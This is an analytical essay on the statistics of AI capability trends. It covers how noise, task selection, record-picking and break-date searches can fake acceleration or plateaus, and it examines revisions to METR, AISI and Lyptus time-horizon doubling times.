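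An analyst can give each AI model a separate ability for each skill. This needs more data, because with only a few scores per AI model, many combinations of abilities fit equally well and the choice between them depends on the priors. For dangerous capability tests, a simpler arrangement is usually better. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues share information between related areas within a field, such as two kinds of coding, and treat the fields as independent. In dangerous capability testing, results on web attacks would affect estimates for reverse engineering and vice versa, but a cyberattack result would not change an estimate for biology.

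Held-out prediction can show whether extra abilities are worth adding. If adding a second ability reduces the error on unseen results, the skills differ. With only X, Y and Z, however, the test has almost no power. A fit to X and Y would predict a step from C to D of about 0.6 in Z. The observed step in Z is 1.44 with a standard error of 1.29, which is consistent with both the predicted step and one twice as large.

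### Priors about the pace of progress

Some statistical models also include time. They may assume that ability rises along a smooth curve, or that each new release improves on the last by roughly the usual amount. Such a prior helps estimate the ability of an AI model with few results. But it also treats an unusually large improvement as probable noise, which is a problem if the series is meant to detect one.

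Suppose past steps have averaged 0.7, and the prior for a new step is normal with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.3. A new AI model's true improvement is 2, and a source observes exactly that with a standard error of 0.5. The weight on the observation is 0.09/0.34, or 26%, so the estimated step is 1.04, which leaves out most of the improvement beyond the past average.

A heavy-tailed prior reduces the loss. Its peak is similar to a normal prior's, but it gives more probability to large departures, so strong evidence of a jump can outweigh it. In the table, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale replaces the normal curve.

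| Standard error of the observed step of 2 | Normal prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.81 |

The drawback of heavier tails is that they would shrink a lucky result of 2 with the same standard error just as little as a genuine one. They also help little when the evidence is weak. With a standard error of 0.5, the heavy-tailed estimate still removes more than half of the excess over the usual step.

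It is safer to estimate abilities without dates, as both Epoch AI and Nguyen and Fithian do, and then fit the trend using the joint uncertainty in the ability estimates. If sparse data make a time-based prior unavoidable, the analyst can hide half of the newest AI model's results and predict them from the rest. Predictions well below the hidden results are a sign that the prior is smoothing away a real jump.

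## How noise comes to look like acceleration or a plateau

Once the AI models' results are on one scale, an analyst usually fits a line through them and reports its slope. Modest errors in the results can leave that slope very uncertain. Suppose developers release five AI models six months apart, and the true time horizon doubles every six months. Each estimate has an independent error that is within a factor of two either way 95% of the time, which is roughly the size of METR's error bars.

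On a scale of doublings (logarithms to base 2), the time horizon rises by 1 from each AI model to the next, and a factor of two is also 1. Each point therefore has a standard error of 1/1.96, or 0.51 doublings. For a line fitted by least squares:

standard error of the slope = standard error of a point / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

The dates lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 six-month intervals from their average. The squares of these distances add up to 10, so the slope has a standard error of 0.51/√10, or 0.16. In 95% of such series, the fitted slope falls between 0.68 and 1.32 doublings per six months, which means a doubling time between 4.6 and 8.8 months.

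With only three consecutive AI models, the squares add up to 2, the standard error rises to 0.36, and the range for the doubling time becomes 3.5 to 20 months. The range is lopsided because the doubling time is 1 divided by the slope, so a slope near zero gives a very long doubling time.

| What the analyst fits | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|
| Five AI models, independent errors | 4.6 to 8.8 months |
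| Three AI models, independent errors | 3.5 to 20 months |
| Five AI models, half the error variance shared | 4.9 to 7.7 months |
| The same, but with new tasks after the third AI model | 4.4 to 9.6 months |

Errors that come from common tasks partly cancel in a slope, as they did in the gap between B and D, until the source replaces its tasks. The first three AI models then share one error and the last two share another, and the difference between the two errors falls in the middle of the series, where it does tilt the line. The range ends up wider than if the AI models had shared no error at all. On a chart the change of tasks can look like a sudden jump or a stall, in this example by up to a factor of two. (METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 went from 109 to 89 days with its new suite, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).)

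Acceleration is a change in slope, and the error in that change is larger than the error in the slope itself. The slope through the first three AI models is half the gap between the first and the third, and the slope through the last three is half the gap between the third and the fifth. If the third model's result is too high by chance, the first slope rises and the second falls. The difference between the slopes has a standard error of 0.62 doublings per six months, so under steady growth it can reach 1.2 in either direction, which is more than the true slope. In about 15% of such series, the last three AI models seem to progress at least twice as fast as the first three, and in another 15%, at most half as fast.

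### Changing sources and record scores

Chance can make the slope either too steep or too shallow. A changing mix of sources also distorts the slope, in a direction that depends on which tests arrive late. Adding an easy test late looks like acceleration and adding a hard one looks like a plateau, as the plain averages of sources X, Y and Z showed.

Indices that link benchmarks statistically are less prone to this problem, but can still have it. Anthropic calculated its capability index for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the new chart had shifted slightly. Combining older AI models' values from an earlier chart with Opus 4.8's value from the new one would therefore mix a change of tests with a change in ability.

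Ho and colleagues tested how much their version of the index depends on the choice of benchmarks by dropping benchmarks at random and refitting everything, 100 times. The median slope was 0.54 capability units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the selections gave between 0.43 and 0.64. So the rate moved by about a fifth even with 38 benchmarks. An analyst with three sources should expect it to move much more, and can measure how much by leaving out one source at a time.

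Many series keep only the AI models that set a record on release, which favours lucky scores. If four equally capable models come out in the same half-year, with the errors assumed above, the best score will be 0.53 doublings too high on average, or about three months of progress. If developers release one model per half-year at the start of the series and four at the end, this excess appears only at the end and looks like acceleration.

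A lucky record can also produce a false plateau. An AI model that scores double its true time horizon has already matched the score expected of its successor six months later. The successor then has only an even chance of beating that score, and if it fails, the chart shows no new record for a year.

The remedy is to repeat the analysis with different rules for choosing which AI models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four versions of its data. One kept the models that set records, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record. A third interpolated between records day by day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four.

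### Choosing the date of a break

Analysts who suspect acceleration often fit two lines that meet at a break. If they choose the break after looking at the data, they tend to put it where noise bends the series most. In the example of five AI models, a test at the 5% significance level for a bend at the third model gives a false alarm in 5% of series with no real bend. If the analyst tests for a bend at the second, third and fourth models and keeps the most significant result, the false alarm rate is about 11%.

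Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested 5,000 possible dates for a change in slope across 17 record scores from late 2021 to late 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then resampled the AI models, picking new records and a new break each time, which gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines also beat one on AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it counts the break date as a single ordinary parameter, and a free search over dates probably needs a heavier penalty. The resampling shows that the bend doesn't depend on a few AI models, but not how often a steady trend would have produced one.

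The date of the break is the least certain part. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removed 20% of METR's record time horizons at random, thousands of times, and the middle 90% of the estimated break dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview is the usual candidate for the cause because it was the first reasoning model, but it came out in September 2024, after nearly all of those dates.

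The size of the acceleration can also depend on the date chosen for the break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises Anthropic's analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, 2.00 times at Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.28 times at Claude Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, whose score had large error bars.

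A fair test applies the same search to simulated data. The analyst generates many series from a single steady line with realistic errors, finds the best break in each, and counts how often it improves the fit as much as the real one did. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tested two of its measures this way. One had a clear break in December 2025. The other's best break fell on 11 December 2025, with an F statistic (a measure of the improvement in fit) of 7.2. If the date had been fixed in advance, 7.2 would pass an ordinary 5% test in any series of ten or more AI models. Allowing for the search, the p-value was 0.12, and *TasteVal* kept the single line. It also re-estimated the break date in each of its 1,000 bootstrap draws, so the interval for the doubling time after the break includes uncertainty about the break date.

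Finding the same break in two series is reassuring only if the two series don't share a flaw. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the same measurement artefact may explain both.

### Errors in task difficulty

A time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and those times are noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. When a researcher estimates the length by judgement alone, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

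This noise doesn't average out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too long. An AI model that solves them gets credit for a longer time horizon than it has. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how far the time horizons rose, and extrapolated back to no noise. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changed the estimates for AI models from before Claude Opus 4.5.

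An error that inflates only the newest AI models' results looks like acceleration. If the fifth model's result in the example were too high by the same proportion, the doubling time through the last three models would drop from 6 months to 4.5. METR is very unsure of the correction and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Errors in one direction would be worse than random ones. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, and METR passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025 in either direction.

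Unevenly spaced difficulty, like the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, can also look like a burst of progress.

### Tests that are nearly solved

Success rates flatten when AI models have solved most of a task set. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 0.7 from each AI model to the next, starting from a score of 50%. The scores are then 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, and the gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 5. Converting the scores to log-odds removes this flattening only if every task can be solved. If 5% of the tasks are broken, the log-odds steps calculated from the scores also shrink, from 0.65 to 0.44, so steady progress looks like a slowdown on both scales.

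Time horizon estimates err in the opposite direction, because the upper limit of the interval depends on failures at long tasks. When an AI model fails few of them, some bootstrap samples contain hardly any failures, and the fitted curve crosses 50% success at a length far beyond the longest task. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reported that METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited data.

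By the next AI model, Opus 4.6, the estimate had become fragile. METR recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change could only improve the model's results, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% out to task lengths where METR's suite has almost no tasks. The suite has none longer than 30 hours.

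METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Until METR has longer tasks, an upward or downward bend in the trend above 16 hours is therefore poor evidence of acceleration or a plateau.

### How often a steady trend raises an alarm

Simulation can account for all of these distortions at once. The analyst assumes steady growth, generates scores with the real number of tasks and the real overlaps between sources, applies the same rule for picking records and the same search for a break, and counts how often the search finds a break that isn't there.

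Ho and colleagues ran such a simulation for their index. In a typical set-up, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 AI models spread over ten years, and scored each model on a quarter of the benchmarks. Their detector fits two lines and raises an alarm if the second slope is more than a set multiple of the first. When growth was steady, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend the detector as a prompt for further investigation and say it needs to be used with other evidence.

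The same detector caught a real doubling of the rate within two to three months when all AI models sped up and the noise was moderate. Detection took about four times as long at four times the usual noise level as at half the usual level. The detector goes off easily, which makes it quick but also causes its frequent false alarms.

On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. The threshold was 2, so it raised no alarm. A rule that applies this cutoff without an uncertainty interval around the ratio can miss a real acceleration or flag one that is only noise.

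### Four curves through METR's data

Even good data may not show which kind of curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted a joint statistical model of task difficulty and AI ability to METR's newer data, up to GPT-5.2. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line (steady exponential growth in time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error of their predictions was 0.067 for all four. But their forecasts differ greatly. The S-curve almost never reaches a time horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually do.

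A METR researcher replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The researcher doubted that the other curves would fit the earlier trend well. When the reanalysis added the older data, the four scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The early AI models also added a visible kink that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. None of the four shapes allows for a kink, and the reanalysis did not try a broken line, so it doesn't show whether a line with a break in 2024 would have scored better than all four.

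Much of the exchange concerned the 80% time horizon, which the reanalysis put at about 5 minutes for a recent AI model and METR put at 42. The reanalysis based its figure on the expected success rate on a random task of a given length. METR's researchers said their own method comes close to that, so different definitions don't explain the gap. A statistician who works with METR guessed that the reanalysis came out low because it treated errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. The gap affects the growth rate only if it changes from one AI model to the next.

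METR leaves out S-curves because they look like exponentials before growth has begun to slow. It warns that at that stage, tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good argument against forecasting with an S-curve, but a ceiling could still exist.

Epoch AI got a clearer result by testing curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted eight curves to the early part of a series, scored their predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures (its own index, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks), a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the first rising two to three times as fast. Epoch AI also dropped one observation at a time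 to see whether the best curve changed. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it could not give a precise growth rate.

The two analyses are compatible. Growth since 2023 includes a speed-up that a constant-rate trend line misses, but there are too few data points to determine the future shape of the curve.

### A slowdown that readers saw in 2025

Claims of a plateau should get the same checks. In autumn 2025 a thread on *tdko's Shortform* raised the possibility that exponential growth in time horizons was slowing, and a commenter on *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* asked for a test of a conjectured slowdown after OpenAI's o3.

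METR's estimates seemed to show progress slowing in 2025. The time horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025, then to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the doubling time seemed to lengthen from 3.2 months to 6.3. But METR's interval for o1 ran from 18 to 84 minutes, and its interval for o3 from 46 to 163. The first gain was 1.2 doublings and the second 0.6. If the errors are independent and each interval extends a factor of two either way, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 1.25 doublings, twice the difference itself. Shared tasks would reduce that error, but even if they accounted for half the variance it would still be 0.88, so the apparent slowdown was well within the noise.

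The next results supported opposite conclusions about the trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out in November 2025, with time horizons of 2 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. Measured from o3, the doubling time is 7.7 months if the endpoint is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4.4 months if it is Claude Opus 4.5, so the choice of endpoint could decide an argument about the trend.

After Opus 4.6 was tested in February 2026, the data no longer supported a plateau. Its time horizon on METR's newer suite was 12 hours, compared with about 2 hours for o3. That is a sixfold rise in ten months, or a doubling time of under four months. Excluding the public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, the doubling time is about five months. The data can't settle whether there was a mild slowdown in the middle of 2025.

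A comparison over a longer period would have answered the question sooner. In December 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* contrasted a year of talk about slowing progress with the rise from o1's 41 minutes to Codex-Max's 2 hours 53 minutes. Assuming the same independent errors, that rise implies a doubling time between 3 and 17 months. This range rules out a halt but is easily consistent with a slowdown.

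A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* made a similar claim about the 80% time horizon, seeing stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Opus 4.5 seemed to fit this pattern. Its 50% time horizon was the highest yet, but its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older AI models. The method may be part of the reason. METR reads both figures off one two-parameter curve and explains that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes, but by then METR had corrected its fitting method, which raised 80% time horizons.

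### Real accelerations that weak tests miss

The noise that creates false accelerations also hides real ones. Suppose the rate of progress in the earlier example of five AI models doubles at the third, so that the doubling time falls from six months to three. A 5% test for a change at that date, with independent errors, detects it only 36% of the time. Halving the error of each point would raise this to 89%. With the original errors but seven AI models, and the change at the fourth, the test would detect it 73% of the time.

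A finding of "no significant acceleration" in a short series is therefore very weak evidence of steady growth. Even if the two fitted slopes in the five-model example were identical, the interval for the change would run from −1.2 to 1.2 doublings per six months, which includes both a doubling of the rate and a complete halt. To support a claim of steady growth, the interval has to be narrow enough to exclude any change that would matter to the reader.

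A straight line best fitted Epoch AI's fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI interprets this result cautiously. Progress may really have been steady, because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the series has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

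Missing AI models can also hide an acceleration. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic's development work, for which it had access to results from unreleased AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Before METR added the unreleased models, the estimate was 1.7. Someone with only the public models could have argued for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, as thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the results from the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

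This interval is for the ratio of the slopes and lies well above 1, which is much stronger evidence of acceleration than a line that looks steeper at the end. The estimate could still be wrong for reasons other than chance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up in capabilities on well-defined tasks, along with two of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

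## Published growth rates that were later revised

METR, AISI and Lyptus Research have all published doubling times for the length of task that AI models can complete. METR and AISI each revised theirs within a year. The Lyptus study replaced a 2025 pilot by Sean Peters, whose work led to the creation of Lyptus.

### METR's new task suite

In January 2026 METR enlarged its software suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before. For AI models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.

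The table shows how some of the 50% time horizons changed.

| AI model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

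The trend became steeper because the early results fell and the late ones rose. The old suite gives 4.68 doublings over the 29 months from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the new suite gives 5.93, which shortens the doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.9. Half of the increase in doublings comes from GPT-4's lower result and half from GPT-5's higher one.

METR also moved to a new test platform, which had a small effect on some AI models' results. But it ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old platform, so the change of platform can't explain that model's 35% fall.

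### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the matter

The new doubling time lies inside the old interval. If the two estimates had independent errors, it would be reasonable to conclude that nothing has really changed. The old interval implies a standard error of about 13% and the new one about 10%, which combine to 16% for the ratio between the estimates. On a log scale, the observed change is 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least that large 15% of the time.

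However, METR's intervals allow for an entirely new suite, and METR kept 155 of the old tasks, so its estimate should move much less than the intervals allow. If all 155 tasks contributed the same errors to both estimates, the formula for two sources with overlapping task sets would put the correlation between the estimates at roughly 155/√(170 × 228), or 0.79. METR changed the definition or the human time of 53 of those tasks, and counting only the other 102 gives a correlation of 0.52.

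| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the ratio | Chance of a change this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (entirely new tasks) | 16% | 15% |
| 0.52 (102 unaltered tasks) | 11% | 4% |
| 0.79 (all 155 retained tasks) | 8% | 0.3% |

This calculation weights every task equally. It ignores variation between runs and the slight difference between the lists of AI models METR used to fit the two trends. Even so, chance in the selection of the 73 new tasks does not easily explain the change. METR offers a better explanation, which is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

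METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so neither suite estimates a growth rate for a defined population of software tasks, and neither rate is simply the correct one. The new suite is still better for measuring recent AI models. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

METR's estimated doubling time depends more on the start date of the trend than on the change of suite. On the new suite, it is 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 196-day figure is almost the same as on the old suite. METR did not retest any AI model from before 2023, so the trend since 2019 combines old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new results for the rest.

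### Checks on METR's newest results

One criticism of METR's chart in 2025 was that few tasks fell in the range of lengths that separated the newest AI models. The larger task suite only partly fixed this. In March 2026, METR published checks showing how much the results still depended on a few tasks and on the method of analysis.

A recent correction to published 50% time horizons removed a penalty on steep curves from the fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered recent time horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, so the mistake had made growth look too fast.

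METR tried about ten other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and some that follow the data without a fixed formula. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and using each curve to predict the results on it. A version of the original curve with the same slope for every AI model gave the best predictions.

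The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper end of the suite. The table gives its 50% time horizon under several analyses.

| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 hours |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Removing the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
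| Removing the public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The lowest figure is less than half the highest, a difference of 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth at METR's rate since 2023. METR correctly points out that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the published intervals, but this is weak reassurance because the alternatives mostly move the estimate in the same direction. A best guess for Opus 4.6 would therefore be well below 12 hours.

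The corrections would slow the recent trend without stopping it. Suppose o3's time horizon stays at about two hours, since METR found that neither removing public tasks nor correcting for noise had much effect on AI models of that period. With 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the doubling time between the two is just under four months. With 5 hours 20 minutes, it is about seven months, close to METR's original rate for 2019 to 2025. So the harshest combination of corrections could remove the apparent acceleration between these two AI models, but it would not turn the series into a plateau. (A rate from two AI models is very noisy in any case.)

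Opus 4.6's result is also consistent with the revised doubling time of 131 days. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that doubling time implies about 8 hours at Opus 4.6's release. The standard result was higher, but either correction alone brings it slightly below 8 hours, so it is not evidence of a further acceleration.

In January 2026, a main author on METR's original paper warned on METR's website that many people overstated the precision of its time horizons. By November, a capability update mentioned the difficulty of measuring the newest AI models in its title. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure." METR also estimated a speed-up at Anthropic that month, but this doesn't correct the 131-day figure because it is a ratio between two periods, based on a capability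 index.

### AISI's cyber trend

AISI applies METR's approach to self-contained cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It mainly reports the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

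AISI's post gives no interval for either rate. In the earlier example of five AI models, with a true doubling time of six months and errors the size of METR's, 95% of fitted doubling times fall between 4.6 and 8.8 months, a range that includes both of AISI's figures. But successive estimates from one source share many AI models and tasks, so they should differ less than estimates from two separate series would. A constant doubling time of about six months is therefore possible, but it would require a large chance error in at least one of the two estimates.

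The task lengths add more uncertainty. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few of those six have human timings. If AI models find these six easier than most tasks of that length, the time horizons of the strongest models will be too high and the trend too steep.

AISI limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare AI models over time. Results under this limit understate what newer AI models can do, but without it these models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The published rate therefore describes growth in what AI models can do with a small number of tokens.

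### What the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months covers

AISI checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any single AI model. It refitted the trend with one model left out at a time, which gave doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This range is much narrower than a confidence interval would be, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

In the five-model example, leaving out the first or last AI model typically changes the slope by 0.16 doublings per six months, while the 95% interval for the slope extends 0.32 either way. The leave-one-out range is therefore usually too narrow to serve as a 95% interval, even for errors that affect one AI model at a time.

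The range from leaving out one AI model at a time also does not reflect errors that all the models share. Suppose AISI's experts had overestimated the length of every long task by a factor of two. All the strong models would then have inflated time horizons, and leaving out any one of them would hardly change the slope. Nor would it reveal problems caused by a poor choice of tasks, the token limit or the decision to start in late 2024. The range does show that the trend does not depend on one exceptional model, which was reasonable to check with so few models.

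AISI's resampling of tasks and runs covers more, but the resulting bands show the uncertainty in each AI model's time horizon, not in the doubling time. Unlike METR, AISI also doesn't mention task families when describing its resampling, so the bands may be too narrow if some tasks resemble one another.

### The results that exceeded AISI's trend

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends implied. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every run within the limit, and solved the sixth on every run once AISI removed it.

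This is better evidence of acceleration than a bend found by searching old data, because AISI had estimated the trend before it had these results. But the two AI models attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent confirmations, and six long tasks are too few to show where their success rates would start to fall. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. It also described its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a law, so these results exceeded a trend rather than a forecast.

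When the strongest AI models have nearly solved a test, it can also hide differences between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview. Newer benchmarks revealed a large gap in exploit development. An earlier version of Mythos Preview really had been close to GPT-5.5, so some of the disagreement over how the models compare came from people discussing different versions.

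AISI's later statements all support the faster growth rate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI, describes the April 2026 results as among the largest jumps since AISI began testing. In December, after two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy network, AISI described a rapid advance since April. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow.

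None of this updates the 4.7-month doubling time, because AISI has too few simulated networks to calculate time horizons from them. The December result supports the claim that cyber capability kept growing quickly after April, but it can't distinguish a four-month doubling time from a two-month one.

### Peters's pilot and the Lyptus study

AISI writes its own tasks, whereas Peters and Lyptus combined existing benchmarks, which gave them more tasks but also the problems of pooling. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five sets totaling 552 tasks.

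| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates anchored by some timed tasks |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Fastest team in the original competition |

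Each AI model attempted each task once, with at most 25 tool calls in the hardest sets. Peters fitted the type of curve METR uses to the pooled results and found that the best AI models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. The small o4-mini scored slightly above the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributed this to chance, because a few lucky successes can raise a model's score when it attempts each task only once, and few tasks were longer than about ten minutes.

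The curve assigns the same difficulty to every ten-minute task, whichever set it comes from. It has no term for differences between sources, such as how helpful the set-up was or how the tester timed the tasks. An offset for each set would be hard to estimate, because the sets cover different lengths. Every task over ten minutes comes from a hacking competition, and nearly all the very short ones are terminal commands. If AI models do worse on the long tasks, the cause could be their length, the type of task or the limit on tool calls.

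Human times can distort a result when they come from the fastest team in a competition, which needs much less time than a typical expert. In a discussion of the pilot, Peters agreed that this could be a large part of the reason its time horizons were so much shorter than METR's, because those times had also guided the estimates for other competition tasks. If typical experts need three times as long, correcting all the competition tasks would as much as triple the time horizons of the newest AI models but barely change that of GPT-2, whose few successes were on terminal commands. The doubling time since 2019 would fall only from 5 months to about 4.5.

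The follow-up addressed several of these weaknesses. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) planned three to five runs per task, time estimates by a security professional, and two benchmarks based on real software flaws instead of competition puzzles. Lyptus's 2026 study covered 291 tasks from seven benchmarks and included ten professional security experts. According to Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the published work cost about $70,000, including about $10,000 each for the experts and the AI models' computing.

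Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder reports both figures without intervals. If the errors and spacing since 2024 resembled those of the five-model example, the range around the 5.7-month estimate would be roughly 4.4 to 8.1 months. The real range could be wider because that example leaves out differences between benchmarks.

### A misleading match between two studies

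The pilot's doubling time since 2019 was five months, while Lyptus found 9.8 months for the same period, so growth was only about half as fast in the larger study. Lyptus's 5.7-month figure is closer to the pilot's but covers a different period, so it does not replicate the pilot's result.

Most of the disagreement concerns the oldest AI models. The pilot's trend line doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in mid-2025, so it must start at under a tenth of a second in late 2019. No task in the pilot was that short, so the early end of the line was an extrapolation. On Lyptus's chart, GPT-2 starts at about 30 seconds, at least 300 times the pilot line's starting value.

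This weakens the evidence for acceleration in Lyptus's own series. The time horizon rises from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to three hours, which is 8.5 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a little over four of them came after the start of 2024. That leaves about four for the previous four to five years, or one every 12 to 15 months. If GPT-2's time horizon were really 3 seconds, the earlier period would have 3.3 more doublings, or one every seven or eight months, and much of the apparent speed-up would disappear. A tenfold error for GPT-2 seems plausible, since the pilot and the larger study differ by a factor of 300.

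The estimates for recent dates changed too. Lyptus's figure for early 2026 is 3.1 hours. At the growth rate it found since 2024, that implies roughly 70 minutes for mid-2025, about 12 times the pilot's six minutes. Because both figures are for the same date, the difference can't be real progress and must come mostly from different tasks, human times and limits on the AI models. Joining the pilot's last point to Lyptus's last point would give five doublings in eight months, a rate that neither study supports.

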